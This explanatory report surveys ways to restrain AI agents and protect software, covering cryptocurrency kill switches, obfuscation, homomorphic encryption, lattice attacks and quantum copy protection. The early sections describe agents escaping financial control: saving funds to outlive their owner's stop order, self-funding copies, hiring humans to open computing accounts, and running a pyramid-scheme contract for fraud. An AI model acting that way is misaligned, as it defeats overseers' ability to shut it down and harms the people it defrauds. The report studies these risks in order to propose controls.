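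Marino and Juels acknowledge several exceptions. An exchange can identify a customer who converts coins into ordinary money, and the issuers of some coins can freeze them. The people running a ledger can also agree to reverse its history, as happened at least once on Ethereum. An agent could avoid some of these controls by choosing its coins and exchanges carefully. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that keeps its money in coins without an issuer and buys from sellers who accept them directly.

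Smart contracts raise a further problem because they can keep running after the agent that created them has stopped. In one of Marino and Juels' scenarios, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent would not remove the contract, which could keep taking money from new victims.

### Stop functions in smart contracts

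Marino and Juels suggest that researchers develop stop functions for contracts that agents use. Usually nobody can alter a contract once it is on the ledger, so its creator has to include the stop function from the start. For example, an owner could put an agent's money in a contract that makes payments on request until someone with a particular key orders it to stop. Marino and Juels also propose spending limits, reversible payments, and wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's.

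A stop function can stop only the money still in the contract. Suppose the contract pays the agent $30 a day and the agent spends $24 of it on computing. After 100 days the agent has saved $600, enough to keep running for 25 days after the owner stops the payments. If the contract instead paid the computing company $24 a day directly, the agent would save nothing from the contract and would stop running about a day after the owner stopped the payments.

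The owner has to guard the stop key, as with any remote switch. None of these measures affects an agent that creates its own wallet or writes a contract without a stop function. Marino and Juels therefore recommend testing every agent before release to see whether it can learn to use cryptocurrency on its own.

### When money restrains an agent

People can use money to restrain an agent if they control all of its income, pay for its computing in small amounts and can stop paying before it builds up savings. The agent must also be unable to earn, borrow or steal money elsewhere. An office assistant with a daily computing budget and no wallet meets these conditions fairly well. If an agent has its own income, a wallet that nobody else can empty or freeze, and many sellers to buy computing from, money frees it from this control because it can keep running after its developer stops paying.

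The choice of wallet matters even more once an agent can copy itself. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can halt them all by withdrawing the funds, but so could a thief who copied the wallet's key. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer has no such control. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to the developer as a tax. The developer earns money but gives up much of its control, because the copies can fund themselves with what they keep. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

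An agent that has to earn money for its upkeep may also turn to crime if it discovers that fraud or spam pays better than honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that this could happen even to an agent with a harmless purpose. Raising an agent's costs makes copying slower, but it also increases the pressure to find more profitable work. An agent funded by its owner doesn't face that pressure as long as the owner keeps paying.

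Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds to pay compensation. This would work for money at a bank or an exchange, but it conflicts with their own observation that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet through the ledger's rules. Sellers of computing are easier to regulate. They could look for unusual automated purchases and require proof that a human is responsible for each account. An agent with enough money might evade this check by paying someone to open an account for it, and the website RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for work in the physical world.

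## Programs designed so that they cannot be copied

The locks described so far all depend on some component staying trustworthy, such as an enclave that nobody opens or a ledger whose computers count correctly. Cryptographers have also studied how well mathematics and physics can protect a program when its holder controls every machine it runs on.

A program on an ordinary computer is a list of zeros and ones. Reading the list doesn't change it, so the holder can copy it to a second machine, which will then give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) notes that anyone can copy a classical (non-quantum) program or key bit for bit, so real copy protection has to use quantum states. A classical program can require a certain chip to run, for example by needing a PUF-derived key, but then the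 chip provides the protection. Without trusted hardware, a designer can at best make a classical program unreadable.

### Hiding what a program contains

An obfuscator makes a program's code hard to understand without changing what the program does. Unitree did this informally when it hid the G1 Air's limits in a virtual machine, which the Darknavy team decoded in two weeks. Cryptographers wanted a guarantee, ideally that the obfuscated code would be no more useful to its holder than a locked box that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

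Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can guarantee this for every program. The idea of the proof needs two programs built around two long random numbers, a and b:

- C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on a. If the result is b, D returns a stored private key. Otherwise it returns 0.

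Suppose both programs are in locked boxes. A user has no realistic chance of guessing a, so C always returns 0. D also returns 0 for any program the user can write, because it returns the key only for a program that turns a into b, and the user knows neither number. But a user who has C's obfuscated code can feed it to D without understanding it. Obfuscation must not change what C does, so the code still turns a into b, and D returns the key.

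Barak and colleagues combined two programs into one that reveals its secret to anyone who has its code. A program with a fixed input size cannot take its own code as input, because the code is longer than the input size allows, so they let the user run the code one step at a time on encrypted values.

The proof rules out a tool that would give a studio this guarantee for every skill. It doesn't show that a boxing skill is impossible to obfuscate, because it relies on a kind of program that nobody would write by accident.

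Cryptographers then turned to a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. For example, one might calculate x + x and the other 2 × x. Suppose a studio writes a skill carelessly, but an equally long version exists that does the same thing and hides its secrets well. Once obfuscated, the two versions can't be told apart, so the careless one reveals no more than the careful one would, even if nobody knows how to write the careful one.

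Early attempts to build such obfuscators were repeatedly broken. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions, but it is too slow to use in practice. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the running times as "literally galactic". With cautious settings, they exceed the lifetime of the universe. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge*, the methods combine several demanding cryptographic techniques, and the security proofs often require larger parameters, which slow the methods further.

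Even with a fast obfuscator, a buyer could give a neighbour a copy of an unreadable boxing skill, and it would work on the neighbour's robot. Buterin suggests that blockchains could solve this problem. For instance, a program could require a receipt from a ledger before it answers each question, and obfuscation would stop the holder from removing the check. Every copy would then need a paid receipt for each new question. But the owner would again be relying on other people's machines, since the computers that run the ledger could collude to issue free receipts.

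### Running a model without being able to read it

A small example of homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, uses a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the key holder adds an even number, called noise, and a multiple of 101:

1 → 101 × 7 + 6 + 1 = 714

1 → 101 × 4 + 4 + 1 = 409

To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Someone without the key can multiply the encrypted numbers:

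714 × 409 = 292,026

The product leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. Since 35 is odd, the answer is 1, which matches 1 × 1 = 1. The sum is 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12. Since 12 is even, the answer is 0. Addition therefore shows whether two bits differ, and multiplication shows whether both are 1. These two operations are enough to build any computation.

The noise grows with each multiplication. Multiplying the product by 409 again should still give 1, but the remainder is now 74, which decrypts to 0. Real systems avoid such errors by periodically refreshing the encrypted numbers, a slow step called bootstrapping. They also use far larger numbers, because a key as small as 101 is easy to guess.

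A company could encrypt a model's weights and send them to a data centre it doesn't trust. The host could run and copy the model, but only the key holder could read the answers from any copy. This is close to copy protection, except that the key is ordinary data, so anyone who copies it can decrypt both the answers and the weights.

Homomorphic encryption is still very slow for language models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. One Nvidia H100 took 366 seconds to process it, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same chip. Without encryption, an H100 should need well under a tenth of a second, so the encrypted version is thousands of times slower.

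That time covers only processing the input, before the model writes an answer. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system for generating text under encryption that stores intermediate results instead of recomputing them for every word. *TurboFHE* (November 2026) describes a way to automatically divide encrypted language-model calculations among several graphics chips, but says the calculations still require a lot of computation and memory.

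Fan and colleagues protect the user's prompt but not the model, whose weights the server holds in readable form. Encrypting the weights as well would take more storage and computation. In *Cachemir*'s settings, an encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and takes up to about 29 megabytes, or roughly 880 bytes per number. At that size, eight billion weights could fill about 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Nearly every multiplication would also involve two encrypted numbers, which takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

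A household robot has a further problem because its motors need unencrypted commands. If the robot holds the key that decrypts the commands, its owner may be able to extract the key and use it to decrypt the skill too. If the vendor's server decrypts the commands instead, the vendor could have run the skill there without encrypting it.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Efficient homomorphic encryption relies on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The central one is Learning with Errors (LWE), in which an attacker has to find a list of secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. This is easy with two unknowns, but nobody knows a fast method when there are hundreds and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock.

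In plain LWE, every number in the equations is random. A table for 256 equations in 256 unknowns contains 65,536 numbers. Structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE save space by building the table from one row. Each new row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. This requires storing only 256 numbers, but the pattern might help an attacker.

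On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly:

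n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n, the degree, is the size of each structured block, and k, the rank, is related to the number of blocks. The term poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k is fixed, the time grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. The table shows this difference, leaving out constants and the effect of k.

| Degree n | Exponential growth, 2^n | Quasi-polynomial growth, n^(log₂ n) |
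|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^256 |

The omitted factors make the attack useless against current standards. CIRG estimated that using it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for resisting quantum computers, would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Older attacks are also impractical but need much less computation. The standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, so they never reach the sizes at which the new method would be faster.

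Before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave a harsher verdict in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can "no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expected the field to fall back on plain LWE despite its larger keys. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later update, which adds that the computation the attack requires rises exponentially with the rank. The danger to encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce that requirement.

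CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It recommends continuing to move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support and preferably combining them with a system based on different mathematics. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

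CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that can run without a quantum computer. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, and they use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

Encrypted language models may be more exposed than ML-KEM because they use much larger degrees. Fan and colleagues use CKKS, a scheme that relies on Ring-LWE. *Cachemir* also uses CKKS, with a degree of 65,536. The table gives 2^256 for that degree, well above the 2^128 operations that an attacker is meant to need against *Cachemir*'s 128-bit security. The omitted factors were enormous for ML-KEM, so CKKS is probably not in immediate danger either.

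But this comparison is rough. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the rank, the error size and the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, while *Cachemir*'s is 1,763 bits long. CIRG's estimates cover only the US standards.

GSW is an alternative based on plain LWE. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin considers it unaffected but very inefficient. A model owner choosing between the schemes should consider how long the weights need to stay secret, because a dishonest host could store encrypted weights now and wait for a better attack and a large quantum computer. By then, a robot skill would probably be worthless, but private data in a medical model might still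 be sensitive.

### Programs that run once

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes how to limit copying with very simple trusted hardware. A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice and is useless afterwards. Software alone cannot do this, because the user could copy the program before running it. The design adds hardware tokens that each hold two secret keys. The user can read either key from a token, which then erases the other.

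The rest of the program is ordinary data called a garbled circuit, an idea the computer scientist Andrew Yao developed in the 1980s. The designer breaks the calculation into simple logic steps joined by wires. Every wire has two random keys, one meaning 0 and the other 1. Each step has four encrypted messages, one for each combination of its two inputs. In an AND step, the two keys for 1 open a message containing the output wire's key for 1. The other three messages contain its key for 0. Someone with one key for each of the circuit's input wires can open one message in each step and so reach the answer.

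The user gets the first keys from the tokens, one key for each bit of the input. Because the tokens erase the keys not chosen, the user cannot run the circuit on a second input. A thief can copy the circuit, but the copies don't allow any extra runs, because they all need keys from the same tokens.

A token is simpler than an enclave because it doesn't compute anything. An attacker who measures its power use while it releases a key learns nothing new, because they are about to receive that key anyway. The token only has to protect its second key. But someone who opens the tokens and reads both keys from each can run the program as often as they like.

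One-time programs would use far too many tokens to control a robot. A skill that reads ten 16-bit joint sensors would use 160 tokens per calculation, or 8,000 tokens a second at 50 calculations a second. One-time programs make more sense for rare, valuable actions. An owner could give an agent 256 tokens and a program that signs one payment, identified by a 256-bit hash. A thief who took over the agent could misuse that one signature but could not make a second.

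### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Quantum states don't need tokens because physics prevents copying. The overlap of two quantum states is a number that measures how alike they are. For photons (particles of light), which can be polarised at any angle, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between their polarisations. Identical states have an overlap of 1. Horizontally and vertically polarised photons have an overlap of 0, so a measurement can distinguish them with certainty. Horizontally and diagonally polarised photons are 45 degrees apart and have an overlap of about 0.71, so no measurement can reliably distinguish them.

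Suppose a machine could copy any photon's state onto a blank photon. Consider two possible originals with overlap s. To find the overlap of two pairs of photons, one multiplies the overlaps of their parts. Before copying, both originals come with the same blank, so the overlap is:

s × 1 = s

After copying, each pair contains two photons in the original's state, so the overlap is:

s × s = s²

Under the laws of quantum mechanics, a machine that applies the same rule to every input cannot change the overlap between two inputs. If that overlap is s, copying both inputs would change it to s², so a copier would need s = s², which is true only if s is 0 or 1. For horizontal and diagonal photons, s is about 0.71 and s² is 0.5, so no machine can copy both. Changes left in the machine don't help, because they could only multiply s² by a factor of at most 1, which cannot raise it to s.

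Wootters and Zurek, and independently Dieks, published this no-cloning theorem in 1982. It also explains why ordinary data is easy to copy, because a stored 0 and a stored 1 have an overlap of 0. The theorem applies only to unknown states, so a vendor who knows how to prepare a state can make any number of copies, but a buyer who receives only the state cannot.

### Money that carries its own protection

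The physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed using quantum states for money around 1970, but his paper was not published until 1983. A banknote would contain a serial number and a row of photons, each randomly polarised horizontally, vertically or along one of the two diagonals. The bank would keep a secret list of the directions. To check a note, it would look up the serial number and measure each photon along its listed direction, which leaves a genuine photon unchanged.

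A forger doesn't know which measurement to use, and the wrong one disturbs the photon. Even the best forging method has only a 75% chance per photon of producing two that both pass the check. For a note with 100 photons, the chance is:

0.75^100 ≈ 3 × 10^-13

That chance is about one in three trillion. Such a note would not need a public record of payments, as a coin on a ledger does, because its holder could not give it to two people. But only the bank could check the note, because checking it requires a secret list that anyone could also use to forge notes.

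Aaronson and Christiano's *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) proposed quantum banknotes that anyone could check. Other researchers later broke the concrete version of the scheme. Zhandry then proved that indistinguishability obfuscation could make it secure. An obfuscated program would check the notes without revealing how to make them. Using the scheme would therefore require a practical obfuscator as well as a quantum device.

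### Quantum copy protection

Aaronson extended this idea to software in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009). A seller turns a function into a quantum state, which the buyer can use to compute the function on any input. The scheme is secure if no buyer can split the state into two parts that can each still compute the function.

The buyer can use the program repeatedly, even though measurement usually disturbs a quantum state, because reading an almost certain answer hardly changes the state. For the same reason, quantum states alone cannot create one-time programs for functions with only one right answer per input, as Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013. The buyer could read the answer, reverse the calculation and try another input.

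No scheme can protect a function that people can learn from its outputs. Suppose a program computes f(x) = mx + c with secret values m and c. A buyer who runs it on 0 and 1 gets c and m + c, and can then write an ordinary program for the same function and copy that freely, even if the original program's quantum state cannot be copied.

Some functions are impossible to protect even though nobody can learn them this way. Ananth and La Placa proved this in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), assuming that LWE is hard for quantum computers. Like Barak and colleagues' program, their example reveals its secret to anyone who has working code for it, even if the code is a quantum state. The buyer can then write an ordinary copy.

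Other researchers have found functions that can be copy-protected. Many of their proofs use an oracle model, which assumes that everyone can run certain programs but nobody can look inside them. *More is Less* (2026) gives a scheme that works in this model for any function that people cannot learn from its outputs. Under this scheme, a pirate who buys k copies cannot turn them into k + 1 working programs. This matters to a skill shop because many buyers could pool their copies. *Less is More* (2025) distinguishes between a seller who prepares each copy afresh and one who hands out identical copies, because the two kinds of copies might help a pirate in different ways.

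Outside the oracle model, the security of the *More is Less* scheme seems plausible but has no proof. Ananth and La Placa's result implies that the scheme must fail for some functions once real code replaces the oracles.

Proofs without locked boxes cover fewer functions. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement* reports that researchers have protected all puncturable functions in this way. A function is puncturable if its owner can make a key that computes it on every input except a chosen one, without revealing the output for that input. Many functions used in encryption have this property. The proofs for these broad classes assume that an examiner tests the two pirated programs on independently chosen inputs. Security remains unproved for general classes of functions when both programs receive the same input. The protection of point functions, which accept one secret input and reject all others,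 as a password check does, also remains unproved.

*Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (July 2026) describes a way to encrypt a single bit as a quantum state so that two people cannot both recover it from parts of that state, even if both later receive the key. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. This removes one of the assumptions behind an earlier method of copy protection, although that method still needs an obfuscator for quantum programs. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) also covers leasing, in which a customer returns or destroys a quantum key and the owner can check that the customer no longer has it, which might one day let a vendor rent out skills.

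### How far this is from protecting a large model

A language model doesn't fit the functions in these proofs very well. The functions must be puncturable, which means that the owner can remove the answer to one question without the other answers revealing it. A language model is unlikely to meet this requirement, because its answers to similar questions would probably reveal the missing one. People can also use distillation to learn a good part of a model from its outputs, and no copy protection prevents that.

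The quantum memory might be a smaller obstacle than a model's size suggests. In many designs, the quantum state acts as a key, while an obfuscated ordinary program contains the function and checks the key. The state might then need only hundreds or thousands of qubits (quantum bits), instead of one for each bit of the weights. Researchers are trying to reduce the number further, as in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025).

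But the quantum state has to last as long as the customer wants to use the skill. Qubits are easily disturbed, so error correction has to spread each reliable qubit across dozens or even thousands of physical ones and repair them continuously. A power cut could destroy the skill permanently, and the owner would have no backup, because making one would require copying the state. The vendor would have to issue a replacement and somehow verify that the customer had lost the original.

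Speed is a much greater obstacle. The quantum computer has to run the model's calculation itself, because handing readable weights to an ordinary chip would let the buyer copy them. Suppose it performs a million reliable operations a second, one after another, and each weight requires about 1,000 operations. These are round figures for illustration. A small robot skill with one million weights would need:

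1,000,000 weights × 1,000 operations ÷ 1,000,000 operations per second = 1,000 seconds

A single correction of the robot's balance would take nearly 17 minutes, but it has to happen within 20 milliseconds. A model with eight billion weights would take about three months to produce one word. Running operations in parallel would shorten these times, but they don't include the obfuscation, which currently takes astronomically longer than everything else combined.

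Quantum protection is likely to become useful for small secrets long before it can protect a model. Ben-David and Sattath proposed a quantum token that can sign one message and is then used up. A robot whose wallet held ten such tokens instead of a private key could make ten payments. An attacker who broke in over an ordinary network could still make the robot sign, but could not copy the tokens and spend them again elsewhere.
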